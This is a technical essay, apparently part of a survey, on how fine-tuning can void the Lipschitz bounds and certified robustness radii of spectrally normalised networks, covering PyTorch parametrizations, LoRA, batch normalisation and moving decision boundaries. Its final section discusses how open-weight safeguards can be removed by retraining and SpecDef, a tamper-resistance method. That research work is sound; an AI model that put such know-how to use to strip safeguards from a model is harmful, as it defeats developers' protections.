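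After training, developers often compute the normalised matrix once and store only the result. The predictions stay the same, but the stored matrix is now an ordinary weight, so the first fine-tuning update can raise its norm. Fine-tuning LipNeXt with an ordinary optimiser also drops the constraint, even if the developer hasn't changed the stored network.

Whether a trained network's built-in bound survives fine-tuning can therefore depend on how the network is stored.

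### Adding and removing the normalisation in PyTorch

PyTorch, a widely used neural-network library, supports both arrangements. A developer adds the normalisation to a layer with *torch.nn.utils.parametrizations.spectral_norm*. According to PyTorch's *Parametrizations Tutorial*, functions of this kind store the raw matrix separately, and the program computes the layer's weight from it. Fine-tuning then updates the raw matrix, and the program divides it by its estimated norm whenever the layer needs its weight.

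The bound is only approximate. The program runs one round of power iteration per use by default, and in the documentation's example the normalised layer has a norm of 1.0081. For a convolution, the program reshapes the kernel into a matrix, whose norm can be smaller than the convolution's true norm.

Fine-tuning can create a larger gap between the estimated and true norms. PyTorch updates its estimate of the most stretched direction only while the layer is in training mode, and in evaluation mode it reuses the last estimate. Some developers fine-tune with the whole network in evaluation mode because this also freezes the running estimates of batch normalisation. Suppose the raw matrix is diag(2, 0.5), so that the stored direction is the first coordinate, and fine-tuning changes the matrix to diag(2, 4). PyTorch still estimates the norm as 2, so the layer uses diag(1, 2), which has a norm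 of 2 instead of 1. Switching only the batch-normalisation layers to evaluation mode avoids this.

Developers can remove the normalisation in PyTorch with *torch.nn.utils.parametrize.remove_parametrizations*. By default, this call keeps the current normalised matrix as the layer's weight, so the network computes the same function as before and its bound holds until someone trains it again. The other setting restores the raw matrix, and the bound can then fail before any fine-tuning. If the raw matrices in ten layers each have a norm of 2, the layerwise bound rises from 1 to 1,024.

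Raw matrices tend to grow during normalised training. The gradient that Miyato and colleagues derived is perpendicular to the raw matrix W, so by Pythagoras' theorem a plain gradient step increases the sum of squared entries in W, unless training also includes a penalty that shrinks the weights. This growth does not show in the normalised layer, which divides W by its norm. Restoring the raw matrices may therefore give a much larger bound than the one in force during training.

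### New final layers and LoRA

Fine-tuning can also undo a constraint by adding a layer that the constraint doesn't cover, usually a new final layer for new classes. This layer multiplies the layerwise bound by its spectral norm, which is at least the length of its longest row. In the transfer to CIFAR-10 by Nern and colleagues, that row had a length of 4.4. The same layer on top of a 1-Lipschitz network would give a layerwise bound of at least 4.4, so a certificate that still assumed a bound of 1 would be wrong.

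LoRA adds a correction (α/r)BA to the existing matrix W₀, where r is the rank and α is a constant the developer chooses. If W₀ has been spectrally normalised, its norm is 1, but the norm of the sum can be as large as 1 + (α/r) · σ(BA). With the common choice α = 2r, a matrix BA of norm 0.05 can raise the layer's norm to 1.1. The bound holds at the start of fine-tuning because B is zero, but it can fail as soon as B changes.

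To keep the constraint, the developer has to normalise the sum during fine-tuning. Adding the correction to the raw matrix afterwards restores the bound but changes the network. For example, suppose the layer normalises the raw matrix diag(2, 0.5) to diag(1, 0.25), and the scaled correction is diag(0, 0.5). During fine-tuning the layer computes with diag(1, 0.75). If the developer then adds the correction to the raw matrix, the result is diag(2, 1), which normalises to diag(1, 0.5). The norm is 1, but the correction has only half its intended effect.

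### How far the norm can rise

Let Δ be the total change that fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix W. For a single linear layer, the lemma that Tian and colleagues used for whole models gives

σ(W + Δ) ≤ σ(W) + σ(Δ).

This is a special case of Weyl's inequality, which bounds the change in the k-th largest singular value by σ(Δ) for every k. A small update therefore cannot raise a single layer's norm by much.

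Small increases in layer norms multiply across a network. If a network has 50 layers, each with a norm of 1, and fine-tuning changes each layer by an update of norm 0.1, the layerwise bound can reach 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. With updates of norm 0.01, it can reach only 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.6. Certifying a prediction at a radius of 36/255 requires a margin of roughly 0.2 when the bound is 1, 0.33 when it is 1.6, and 23 when it is 117.

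These are worst cases. A layer reaches a norm of 1.1 only if the update stretches the direction that the layer stretched most and maps it to the same output direction. For example, adding 0.1 to the first entry of diag(1, 0.25) raises the norm to 1.1, but adding it to the second entry leaves the norm at 1. The network's true Lipschitz constant can also stay far below 117 if the layers do not all stretch the same direction most.

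Far fewer updates are harmless to an orthogonal layer, because it has no directions that it stretches less than others. Adding 0.1 to any diagonal entry of the identity matrix raises its norm to 1.1, and adding 0.1 to an off-diagonal entry raises it to about 1.051. Fifty layers with a norm of 1.051 have a layerwise bound of about 12. An update leaves the norm of an orthogonal layer at 1 only if it shortens vectors, or rotates them without stretching any. The best certified networks are therefore particularly vulnerable to losing their bound if someone fine-tunes their stored matrices without the constraint.

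How quickly the total update grows depends on how closely successive steps point in the same direction. Seddik, Louart and colleagues (2020), in *Random Matrix Theory Proves that Deep Learning Representations of GAN-data Behave as Gaussian Mixtures*, studied a simple case in which every training step adds random noise to a weight matrix. They simulated a 100 × 100 matrix with steps of spectral norm about 0.2. Independent random steps partly cancel, so 100 of them add up to an update with a norm of about 2. If all 100 steps were identical, the norm would be 20. Gradient steps on real data are neither random nor identical, so the growth in fine-tuning probably lies somewhere in between. An optimiser that limits the spectral norm of each step, such as Muon, also limits the total change. For example, 1,000 steps of norm 0.0001 cannot change a layer's spectral norm by more than 0.1.

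Seddik and colleagues also simulated a correction after every step, which reduces the largest singular value to a target if it exceeds that target. They proved that the norm then stays bounded with high probability, but the proven limit is higher than the target. With a target of 1 and the sizes in their simulation, the limit is about √2 per layer, because each correction reduces only one singular value while the random step raises many. That is a modest limit for one layer, but across 50 layers the limits multiply to a bound of about 34 million. Correcting the weights between steps is therefore weaker than normalising them inside the computation, unless each correction reduces every singular value above the target.

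### Concentrated and spread-out updates

The concentration effect that Barsbey and colleagues described for weight matrices also applies to updates. Two updates can have the same Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) but very different spectral norms. The two norms are equal for a rank-one update, but if an update has 1,000 equal singular values, its spectral norm is smaller by a factor of √1000, or about 32.

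In the 50-layer network, a rank-one update with a Frobenius norm of 0.1 in each layer can raise the bound to 117. If each update has the same Frobenius norm but spreads it over 1,000 equal singular values, the bound can reach only about 1.17.

LoRA limits how many directions an update can spread across, so the update's spectral norm is at least half its Frobenius norm at rank 4 and at least a sixteenth at rank 256. Full fine-tuning can spread its update across every direction, but does not necessarily do so. The available measurements of how updates spread in practice come from language models with ordinary pre-training and no Lipschitz constraint.

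### Singular values before and after fine-tuning

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the weight matrices of language models before and after fine-tuning. They used the small model RoBERTa on six text-classification tasks and the larger LLaMA2-7B on code and mathematics. For each of the ten singular vectors with the largest singular values in a fine-tuned matrix, they looked for a similar one in the original matrix.

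After full fine-tuning, almost every strongly stretched direction in a weight matrix resembled a direction in the original matrix and had a similar singular value. After LoRA, many matrices contained a strongly stretched direction that resembled none of the original ones, called an intruder dimension. The singular values of these intruder dimensions grew during training, and four variants of LoRA also produced them.

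Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, attribute the difference to how concentrated the updates are. They fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and found that the updates were spread over roughly 385 and 345 directions. These figures are participation ratios, which equal k for an update with k equal singular values and fall when a few values dominate. With 385 equal values, the spectral norm would be about a twentieth of the Frobenius norm. LoRA concentrates a comparable Frobenius norm in at most r directions, where r is its rank.

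They also used each weight matrix's original singular values to derive a threshold, the strength at which a rank-one update in a random direction produces a singular value just above the largest existing one. In the two fully fine-tuned models, the strongest part of the update outside the main original directions was typically below 1% of this threshold.

With LoRA at rank 256, results varied widely between models. The table gives the share of weight matrices in which Xie and Alanwar found at least one intruder after training.

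| Source model | Matrices with an intruder |
|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | 8–17% |
| Mamba-2.8b | 45% |
| Mistral-7B | 91% |

These shares were measured directly, without using the threshold formula. The formula predicted when an intruder would appear to within a factor of two for 82% of matrices. Using each fine-tuned model's median measured value as the prediction for all its matrices did about as well, at 83%, but requires measuring the intruders first. The formula was more useful for predicting which matrices would have an intruder at all.

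The strength of training mattered as much as the method. When Xie and Alanwar halved the learning rate for Mistral, the share of matrices past the point where an intruder appears fell from 91% to 27%, and the model did about equally well on the new task. Raising the rank from 8 to 256 in Mistral increased the share with intruders from 49% to 91%, even though a higher rank allows a more even spread. Shuttleworth and colleagues saw intruders become rarer only at even higher ranks, and found none in a LLaMA2-7B model fine-tuned on mathematics at rank 2,048.

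Counting intruders can miss the updates that raise a layerwise Lipschitz bound most, because it does not measure the spectral norm. An update along the direction that the matrix already stretches most creates no new direction but raises the norm by the update's full strength. Xie and Alanwar constructed concentrated updates of this kind for about 24 matrices in Qwen and found no intruders at any strength. Conversely, an intruder may have only the fifth-largest singular value in its matrix, in which case it leaves the norm unchanged.

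The results may also understate the effect on certified networks. In the pre-trained language models, a few singular values are much larger than the rest, so an update can raise one of the smaller values considerably before it overtakes the largest. An orthogonal matrix has no such gap. For a square orthogonal matrix and an update of strength θ, the equation used by Xie and Alanwar reduces to

λ − 1/λ = θ,

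where λ is the new largest singular value. The threshold is zero, since any positive θ gives a λ above 1. For θ = 0.1, λ is about 1.051, the same as when 0.1 is added off the diagonal of the identity matrix. The immunity of OLMo-2 would not carry over to a network with orthogonal layers.

The evidence for full fine-tuning is more encouraging. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that singular values stayed close to the original ones, and *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* likewise describes them as nearly fixed. If a spectrally normalised classifier behaved the same way, its layerwise bound might rise only a little, even without enforcement. But small increases compound across layers. Over 50 layers, an increase of 2% per layer multiplies the bound by 2.7, and an increase of 5% multiplies it by 11.5. A developer can check a particular model by measuring every layer's norm after fine-tuning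 and using the product of the new norms for certification.

### Batch normalisation

A network's Lipschitz bound can also rise while every weight matrix stays fixed, because batch normalisation divides each channel by the square root of its running variance. This variance changes whenever the network processes images in training mode.

Suppose the learned factor γ is 1 and the new task's images produce activations with a fifth of the old standard deviation. The variance falls from 1 to 0.04, and the multiplier rises from 1 to 5 without any gradient steps. If each batch moves the running estimate a tenth of the way towards the new variance, the multiplier is 1.6 after 10 batches and 4.7 after 50.

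Ordinary accuracy may not reveal the problem, because the multiplier restores the activations to the usual spread that the later layers depend on. But it also multiplies an attacker's change by 5, and the limit on the size of that change has not shrunk along with the activations.

Batch normalisation can undo spectral normalisation. If a developer divides a convolution's weights by 10, the standard deviation of its outputs falls by a factor of 10 and the running variance by a factor of 100. Batch normalisation divides by the square root of the running variance, so its multiplier rises by a factor of 10, and the two layers together compute almost the same function as before.

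Clipping is harder to undo, because it lowers only the singular values above a limit and so changes their relative sizes. Still, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram (2024), in *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers*, found that batch normalisation compensated for much of the effect of clipping. They trained a small network, with one convolution followed by batch normalisation, on handwritten digits and clipped the convolution to various norms. The norm of the batch-normalisation layer grew as the limit was lowered, so the norm of the two layers combined fell only slightly.

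The same problem appeared in an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10. Each convolution had a norm close to 1, but some had much larger norms when combined with the batch normalisation that followed. A developer who checked only the convolutions would have wrongly concluded that the network was well constrained.

They then tried three ways of handling batch normalisation. The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 with the same residual architecture. The projected gradient attack used 50 steps and a limit of 0.02. The last column gives accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack.

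| Network | Unaltered | Projected gradient | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 94.77 | 22.15 | 13.85 |
| Convolutions clipped | 95.28 | 24.48 | 24.31 |
| Convolutions and batch normalisation clipped separately | 90.59 | 25.97 | 41.50 |
| Convolutions clipped, and also their combination with batch normalisation | 94.63 | 25.02 | 33.77 |
| Convolutions clipped, batch normalisation removed | 92.08 | 41.37 | 56.28 |

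Clipping the convolutions alone barely improved accuracy under the projected gradient attack. Removing batch normalisation as well raised that accuracy to 41.37%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 3 points. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues attribute the weak result of clipping alone to the large combined norms.

Their other results only partly fit this explanation. When they clipped the combination directly, its norm came close to the target, but accuracy under the projected gradient attack was still only 25.02%. The clipping had not fully converged, which may account for some of the difference. Earlier studies cited in the paper suggest that batch normalisation may also weaken a network in ways unrelated to its norm. Testing an unclipped network without batch normalisation would help separate the two effects.

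Batch normalisation can't always be removed, since a second, more complex architecture did no better than guessing without it. Clipping the convolution and batch normalisation layers separately keeps the bound valid but constrains the network more than necessary, because the product of their norms can be much larger than the norm of the two combined. In the residual network, clipping them separately lowered ordinary accuracy by more than 4 points compared with clipping the convolutions alone, while clipping the combination lowered it by less than 1 point.

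All these networks were trained from scratch, so the experiments do not show how much batch normalisation would compensate during fine-tuning. It can compensate if the variance changes or γ is trainable, and both are true in ordinary fine-tuning. Freezing the running estimates stops the variance from changing, and doing so preserved some robustness in the *CARTL* transfers. However, γ can still grow unless the developer freezes or limits it too.

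## Whether an intact bound protects when the decision boundary moves

Even if a developer avoids all these problems and the network's Lipschitz constant is still 1 after fine-tuning, individual predictions can lose their protection. A certified radius is a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant, and the constraint limits only the constant. Fine-tuning can still shrink the margin by moving the decision boundary closer to the input.

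### Shifting and rotating the boundary

A classifier with one score and two input coordinates can demonstrate this. Let f(x) = x₁, where a positive score means one class and a negative score the other. At the point (0.5, 0.02) the score is 0.5, and since the Lipschitz constant is 1, the certified radius is also 0.5. Suppose the positive class is correct, and fine-tuning changes the score in one of these ways.

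| Score function | Lipschitz constant | Score at (0.5, 0.02) | Prediction | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ (no change) | 1 | 0.5 | Right | 0.5 |
| x₁ − 0.45 | 1 | 0.05 | Right | 0.05 |
| x₁ − 0.6 | 1 | −0.1 | Wrong | 0.1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0.02 | Right | 0.02 |

Subtracting 0.45 from the bias moves the boundary from x₁ = 0 to x₁ = 0.45 and removes 90% of the certified radius at the point x₁ = 0.5. Subtracting 0.6 moves the boundary past the point, so the classifier gives the wrong answer and certifies it to a radius of 0.1. BitFit trains only biases, so it can remove the protection without changing any weight matrix.

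Replacing x₁ with x₂ rotates the weight vector from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The vector's length, which is its only singular value, stays at 1, but the radius falls to 0.02. The same can happen in a network of orthogonal matrices, because multiplying an orthogonal matrix by a rotation, as LipNeXt's optimiser does, leaves it orthogonal. Exact orthogonality therefore does not guarantee that a given input stays protected.

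The example needs a quarter turn because the point lies almost in the direction of the weight vector. For an image, a far smaller rotation can be enough. A uniform medium-grey CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values of 0.5, so its Euclidean length is 27.7. If a weight vector of length 1 gives this image a score of 36/255, just enough to certify a radius of 36/255, the angle between the two vectors is about 89.7 degrees. Turning the weight vector by 0.3 degrees can then bring the score to zero.

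In every row of the table, the certified radius already equals the true distance to the boundary, so a better certificate would not recover any of the lost protection.

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, prove a much more general result. For any classifier that divides the inputs into two closed regions, some function with Lipschitz constant 1 has exactly the same decision boundary, and its slope is 1 almost everywhere. The constraint therefore limits how steep the score is, but not where the boundary runs or how complicated it is. They trained a 1-Lipschitz network to fit a boundary shaped like a snowflake, and another to reach 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels.

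They argue from these results that 1-Lipschitz networks are flexible enough for difficult tasks, contrary to what other researchers had thought. The same flexibility allows fine-tuning to move the decision boundary almost anywhere without violating the constraint.

### Average radii and the choice of loss

A developer who monitors only the average certified radius may not notice that the boundary has moved. Béthune and colleagues analyse an average that counts the radius of a correct prediction as positive and the radius of a wrong one as negative. If both classes have equal weight, subtracting the same amount from every score moves the boundary but leaves this average unchanged.

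For example, suppose a positive input scores 0.5 and a negative input scores −0.5. Both predictions are correct, and the radii add up to 1. Subtracting 0.6 from both scores gives −0.1 and −1.1. The classifier now gets the positive input wrong, but the total is still −0.1 + 1.1 = 1. A large enough shift would misclassify the whole positive class without changing the average. Béthune and colleagues also prove that for some pairs of classes, even ones that do not overlap, every 1-Lipschitz classifier that maximises this average is wrong almost half the time. Measuring certified robust accuracy for each class would reveal the problem.

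The loss also affects where the boundary settles. In the usual two-class loss, Béthune and colleagues multiply the score by a factor τ. An ordinary network can make up for a small τ by increasing its scores, but a 1-Lipschitz network cannot. Training it with a small τ favours large average radii over accuracy, while a large τ favours accuracy. In one of their examples, each class has a large cluster with 90% of the data and a small one with the rest. When τ is low, the network treats the small clusters as noise.

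Most software sets τ to 1 by default, which Béthune and colleagues consider partly responsible for the poor reputation of 1-Lipschitz networks. With a well-chosen loss setting, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. If a source model were trained with a carefully chosen τ and then fine-tuned with the default, the decision boundary would probably move even on the original data. Béthune and colleagues did not test fine-tuning.

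### How much change a certificate can absorb

Part of a certificate survives if fine-tuning changes the score only a little. Let f(x) be the old score, and suppose the new score at x differs from it by at most η, where η is smaller than |f(x)|. The new score then has the same sign, and its size is at least |f(x)| − η. If the new Lipschitz constant is at most L_new, it follows that

new certified radius ≥ (|f(x)| − η) / L_new.

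If the old score is 0.5, the score changes by at most 0.2, and the new Lipschitz constant is 1.3, the radius is at least 0.3 / 1.3, or 0.23. It would be at least 0.38 if only the constant had changed, and at least 0.3 if only the score had changed. In this example, the movement of the boundary reduces the guaranteed radius more than the increase in the constant does.

With more than two classes, the top class's score can fall by η while another class's rises by η, so the new radius is at least (M − 2η) / (√2 · L_new), where M is the old margin. The lemma on small changes to a 1-Lipschitz network gave a radius of 0.45 for a margin of 0.7 and a new constant of 1.1, assuming the margin had not shrunk. If each score can change by 0.1, the guaranteed radius falls to 0.32.

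A developer can find η for a single input by running both models, but can then compute the new radius directly from the new margin. The inequality is more useful as a guarantee for untested inputs, which requires a limit on η that holds for all of them.

One way to get such a limit is to restrict how much the weights change. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that show, without revealing the weights, that an update stayed within declared limits. The paper notes that if the update has a Frobenius norm of at most ε, the output changes by at most a constant times ε. This constant measures sensitivity to the weights, not to the input. The paper also warns that the limit can be conservative and that the proofs constrain the parameters, not the model's behaviour.

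A single linear layer shows how loose the limit can be. An update Δ changes the layer's output at x by at most σ(Δ) · ‖x‖, where σ(Δ) is its spectral norm. For the grey CIFAR-10 image, an update of norm 0.01 can change the output by 0.28, twice the score needed to certify a radius of 36/255, but it raises the layer's Lipschitz constant from 1 to at most 1.01. The output can change this much because the update acts on the whole input, while the Lipschitz constant applies only to the small difference between two inputs.

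The limit on η also grows with depth. Suppose a 50-layer network has no biases, and every matrix has a norm of 1 before and after fine-tuning. If the change to each matrix has a norm of 0.01, the output for the grey image can move by up to 50 × 0.01 × 27.7, or about 13.9. Real updates would rarely add up in this way, but a guarantee has to allow for it. Subtracting an average image from every input would reduce the inputs' norms and therefore the limit.

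Constrained networks are also sensitive because their scores are small. A Lipschitz constraint keeps the slope low everywhere, and the same change in scores moves the boundary further where the slope is low. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026) studies networks whose weights have been rounded to save memory, and compares how far the boundary moves near an input with the input's distance from it. A high ratio of movement to distance means the boundary may cross the input.

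The ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2 on the photograph that Brau and colleagues used to compare two networks. Reducing that margin by 0.2 would remove about 2% of it. The 1-Lipschitz network's radius of 0.24 corresponds to a margin of about 0.34, and the same reduction would lower the radius to 0.10, which still exceeds ResNet-56's distance of about 0.07. Fine-tuning may also change a constrained network's scores less than an ordinary network's, which would offset some of this sensitivity.

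Keeping η small for every input would defeat the purpose of most fine-tuning. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) points out that a useful update must change the model's decisions on some inputs. It proposes that developers declare in advance where the model may change, then test on real inputs whether the change stayed within those limits. An average over all inputs is not enough, because in the paper's editing experiments an update could look local on average while completely changing the model's behaviour on one group of inputs.

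### Rescaling the whole network

Multiplying all of a network's scores by a positive number changes the margins and the Lipschitz constant by the same factor, so every certified radius stays the same, as in the two-layer example.

Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, use this argument against penalising the spectral norm. Their networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network, by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. To make the analysis tractable, they leave out the ReLU activations. The scores are then

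S · X · W,

where X contains the features of all nodes, S mixes the features of neighbouring nodes, and W is the product of the layers' weight matrices. An attacker who adds a change D to the features changes the scores by S · D · W.

Multiplying W by α multiplies both expressions by α. Training can therefore reduce a penalty on the spectral norm of W by shrinking W, which leaves an attack exactly as effective relative to the margins. Mafi and colleagues conclude that a defence has to stabilise the network's outputs instead.

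They calculate the worst perturbation for the simplified network and penalise the change it causes in the real network's outputs. The table gives the percentage accuracy on three citation networks, both unaltered and under their own attack.

| Dataset | Unaltered, ordinary training | Unaltered, with penalty | Under attack, ordinary training | Under attack, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.7 | 82.2 | 16.0 | 41.3 |
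| CiteSeer | 69.9 | 68.2 | 15.4 | 33.2 |
| PubMed | 78.1 | 75.9 | 40.6 | 42.6 |

The gains on Cora and CiteSeer are large, but Mafi and colleagues penalised the same direction that their attack uses. They did not test attacks designed to evade the defence by using other directions.

Their argument is decisive against shrinking all the weights by the same factor, but weaker against spectral normalisation combined with a fixed-margin loss. If the Lipschitz constant cannot exceed 1 and the margin is set at 0.2, smaller scores increase the loss and the network cannot simply scale them up, so training has to change the shape or position of the boundary. A penalty can also change the relative sizes of the singular values, which the rescaling argument does not cover.

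A change in the bound after fine-tuning can therefore be misleading in either direction. If fine-tuning raises a network's constant from 1 to 3, the developer can restore it to 1 by dividing the final layer's weights and biases by 3, but this also divides the margins by 3, so no radius improves. If fine-tuning also tripled the margins, no radius shrank when the constant rose.

### New classes and wrong answers

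When fine-tuning replaces the classes, the source model's certificates no longer apply, because its margins do not carry over to the new boundaries.

Adding a class while keeping the old ones can also invalidate a certificate. At the input (0.9, 0.2), the two-layer example has a margin of 0.7 and, with its true Lipschitz constant of 1, a certified radius of 0.495. If the developer adds a third class whose score is always 0.85, the Lipschitz constant is still 1 because a constant score has no slope. But the margin falls to 0.05 and the certified radius to 0.035, and an attacker can change the prediction by lowering the first coordinate by slightly more than 0.05.

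A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, so it protects wrong answers as well as right ones. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness would require having the right answer at prediction time.

In the one-score example, the more fine-tuning overshoots, the larger the certified radius for the wrong answer. Subtracting 0.6 gives a radius of 0.1, and subtracting 1.5 gives a radius of 1. A system that accepts any prediction with a large radius would be more likely to accept the second error than the first. Certified robust accuracy avoids this problem, but measuring it requires labelled test data for the new task.

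Moving the decision boundary can also improve the model. If the source model misclassified an input, its certificate guaranteed that nearby inputs would get the same wrong label, and fine-tuning has to invalidate that certificate to correct the error.

### Measuring the distance to the boundary

The distance from an input to the decision boundary is the size of the smallest change that alters the prediction. For a single linear score w · x + b, this distance is exactly |w · x + b| / ‖w‖. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) extends the formula to neural networks by treating the network as linear around the current input. It calculates the smallest change that would reach the boundary under that approximation, applies it, and repeats these steps until the predicted class changes.

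Any successful attack gives an upper limit on the true distance to the decision boundary, and a certified radius gives a lower limit. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided the size of DeepFool's perturbation by the norm of the image, and found an average of 0.030 for a small CIFAR-10 network and 0.0019 for GoogLeNet, a larger network trained on ImageNet. Both networks had ordinary training with no Lipschitz constraint.

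The estimate depends heavily on the method. For the same GoogLeNet, the fast gradient sign method gave 0.047, about 25 times the DeepFool estimate. Part of the gap arises because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the fast gradient sign method with one step size for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. A comparison of a source model with its target model therefore needs the same method for both.

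Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also fine-tuned networks with adversarial examples added to the training data. This made the networks significantly more robust, although fine-tuning on overly large perturbations made them less robust. Fine-tuning can therefore move the boundary away from the inputs or toward them, depending on the data.

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks without a Lipschitz constraint on CIFAR-10 and two sets of small greyscale images. After every pass through the data, they used DeepFool to measure the average distance from the images to the decision boundary. This distance jumped after the first pass, then declined and never returned to its peak. It was still declining late in training, when error rates were already low. Misclassified images were closer to the boundary than correctly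 classified ones.

Adversarial training greatly reduced the decline in distance to the decision boundary in the same architectures, so Mickisch and colleagues doubt that the networks were too small to combine accuracy with a large distance. They also doubt that overfitting caused the decline, because the distance fell while accuracy on new images was still improving.

This resembles the rise and fall of accuracy under attack that Li and colleagues saw in fine-tuning, but Mickisch and colleagues trained their networks from scratch. The trend also may not carry over to constrained networks. An ordinary network can reduce its loss by making its scores steeper, even if the boundary moves closer to the images. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot do this, so it has to increase its margins by moving the boundary farther from the images.

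Adversarial training does not guarantee a distance either. *Not So Robust After All* (2023) used DeepFool to measure the distance from inputs to the decision boundary in adversarially trained 18-layer residual networks. One network was trained against attacks that limit the change in each pixel value, and its average distance was smaller than the limit used in training.

Whether a moving boundary endangers an input depends on how far the boundary moves compared with its distance from the input. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) compared these distances for pairs of separately trained models, including a neural network and a support vector machine, on handwritten digits. For most pairs and directions, the two models' boundaries were closer to each other than a typical test image was to either. If the boundaries of different kinds of models are this close, those of a source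 model and its target model might be at least as close when the task stays the same. But such closeness would also help attackers who reuse adversarial examples from a public source model, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) assumes that fine-tuning usually changes the decision boundary, and uses this to test whether one model descends from another. The method takes inputs near the source model's boundary and examines how the suspected descendant responds to them. It is designed to identify a model's origin, not to measure how far an attacker must move an input to cross the boundary.

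None of these studies measured the distance to the decision boundary before and after fine-tuning in a Lipschitz-constrained network. Such a network would allow a clearer test, because its certified radius is a lower limit on that distance and a successful attack gives an upper limit. For the same input and classes, the boundary has provably moved closer if an attack on the target model succeeds within the source model's certified radius. It has provably moved away if the target model's certified radius exceeds the size of a successful attack on the source model.

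### Recomputing certificates and restoring margins

Supporters of built-in bounds can reply that nobody has to rely on the old certificates. If the architecture still enforces the bound after fine-tuning, calculating a new radius takes one forward pass. A system that calculates a radius with every prediction automatically uses the current margin. If the architecture does not enforce the bound, the developer first has to measure the layers' norms again.

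Repeating a formal verification can take much longer. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) examines networks for automated driving, which developers regularly fine-tune after the networks encounter unfamiliar situations. After fine-tuning, an earlier proof that a network's outputs stay within a safe range may no longer hold.

A developer can reuse the old proof one layer at a time. For each layer, the original verification computes a set that contains every output the layer can produce. If each fine-tuned layer still maps the previous layer's set into its own, and the last layer's outputs are still safe, the old conclusion holds for the fine-tuned network. Each check involves only one layer, so the checks can run in parallel. If a check fails, the developer can try to verify several layers together.

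Cheng and Yan tested their methods on a model vehicle that followed a lane with a camera. In the best case, proving safety again took 0.16% of the original time. They designed the checks for small updates, such as fine-tuning with a very low learning rate, and for cases where the network stays the same but must handle a wider range of inputs.

New certificates measure the remaining protection but do not restore what fine-tuning has removed. To restore it, the developer has to enlarge the margins by including them in the fine-tuning loss. Brau and colleagues describe several suitable losses. One of them, EMMA, adapts the required margin to each image's runner-up class, so training concentrates on the class most likely to replace the right one. The loss used for BRONet puts less weight on images whose margins are already large, which leaves more capacity for the rest. A developer could use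 either loss in fine-tuning, because neither depends on the source model's margins.

If the target model must also stay robust on the source task, the developer needs examples from that task. Without them, training can enlarge the margins of the new images while moving the boundary closer to the old ones. Even with those examples, the two tasks may require different boundaries, in which case the trained boundary has to be a compromise.

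These remedies work only if the person fine-tuning the network wants to preserve its robustness. Someone who cares only about accuracy on the new task can leave the margins out of the loss, and a constraint on the layers does not stop the boundary from moving.

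## Whether spectral control can resist deliberate retraining

A developer can keep enforcing a Lipschitz constraint during fine-tuning, but anyone else who has the weights can train the model without it. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and change.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that a safeguard on an open-weight language model has to be in the weights themselves, because a bad actor can extract the weights from any software around them. Spectral normalisation is partly such software, because whoever runs the training can leave out the step that divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm.

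Some researchers have instead tried to use singular values to make a model's weights hard to retrain. They are worried about someone who trains a published model to do what its developer tried to prevent, rather than someone who makes small changes to its inputs.

### Sensitivity to inputs and to weights

A Lipschitz constraint limits how much a network's output can change when its input changes, but fine-tuning changes the weights. A network that is insensitive to changes in its input can still be extremely sensitive to changes in its weights.

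Suppose a network has two weights and computes w₂ · w₁ · x. If both weights are 1, the output equals the input. The output also equals the input if w₁ is 0.01 and w₂ is 100, so both versions have a Lipschitz constant of 1. But adding 0.01 to w₁ changes the output for x = 1 from 1 to 1.01 in the first version, and from 1 to 2 in the second.

This affects how fast the network can learn. Suppose the correct output for x = 1 is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The curvature of the loss measures how quickly its slope changes as the weights change. Here the largest curvature is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 in the first version and about 10,000 in the second. In a direction with curvature c, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηc, where η is the learning rate. If ηc is above 2, the error grows at every step. The learning rate can therefore be at most 1 in the first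 version and about 0.0002 in the second.

*The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) describes the same effect in ReLU networks. Multiplying one layer by a positive number and dividing the next layer by the same number preserves the function, but makes one layer's gradients smaller and the other's larger. Rescaling can also help training, and *Path-conditioned training* (2026) studies how to choose the scales well.

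### How SpecDef works

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to slow training down. Their method, SpecDef (spectral deformation), changes a model once, before release. The change leaves the model's outputs the same but makes the curvature of its loss so large that ordinary fine-tuning fails.

Their theory uses a constant that limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change as the weights change. This is also a Lipschitz constant, but not the one used in certification. If the gradient's constant grows by a factor of 100, the number of steps in the standard guarantee for gradient descent also grows by a factor of 100. For Nesterov's accelerated method, which has the best possible guarantee among methods that use only gradients, the number grows by a factor of 10. These are worst-case guarantees, so a particular training run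 may be faster.

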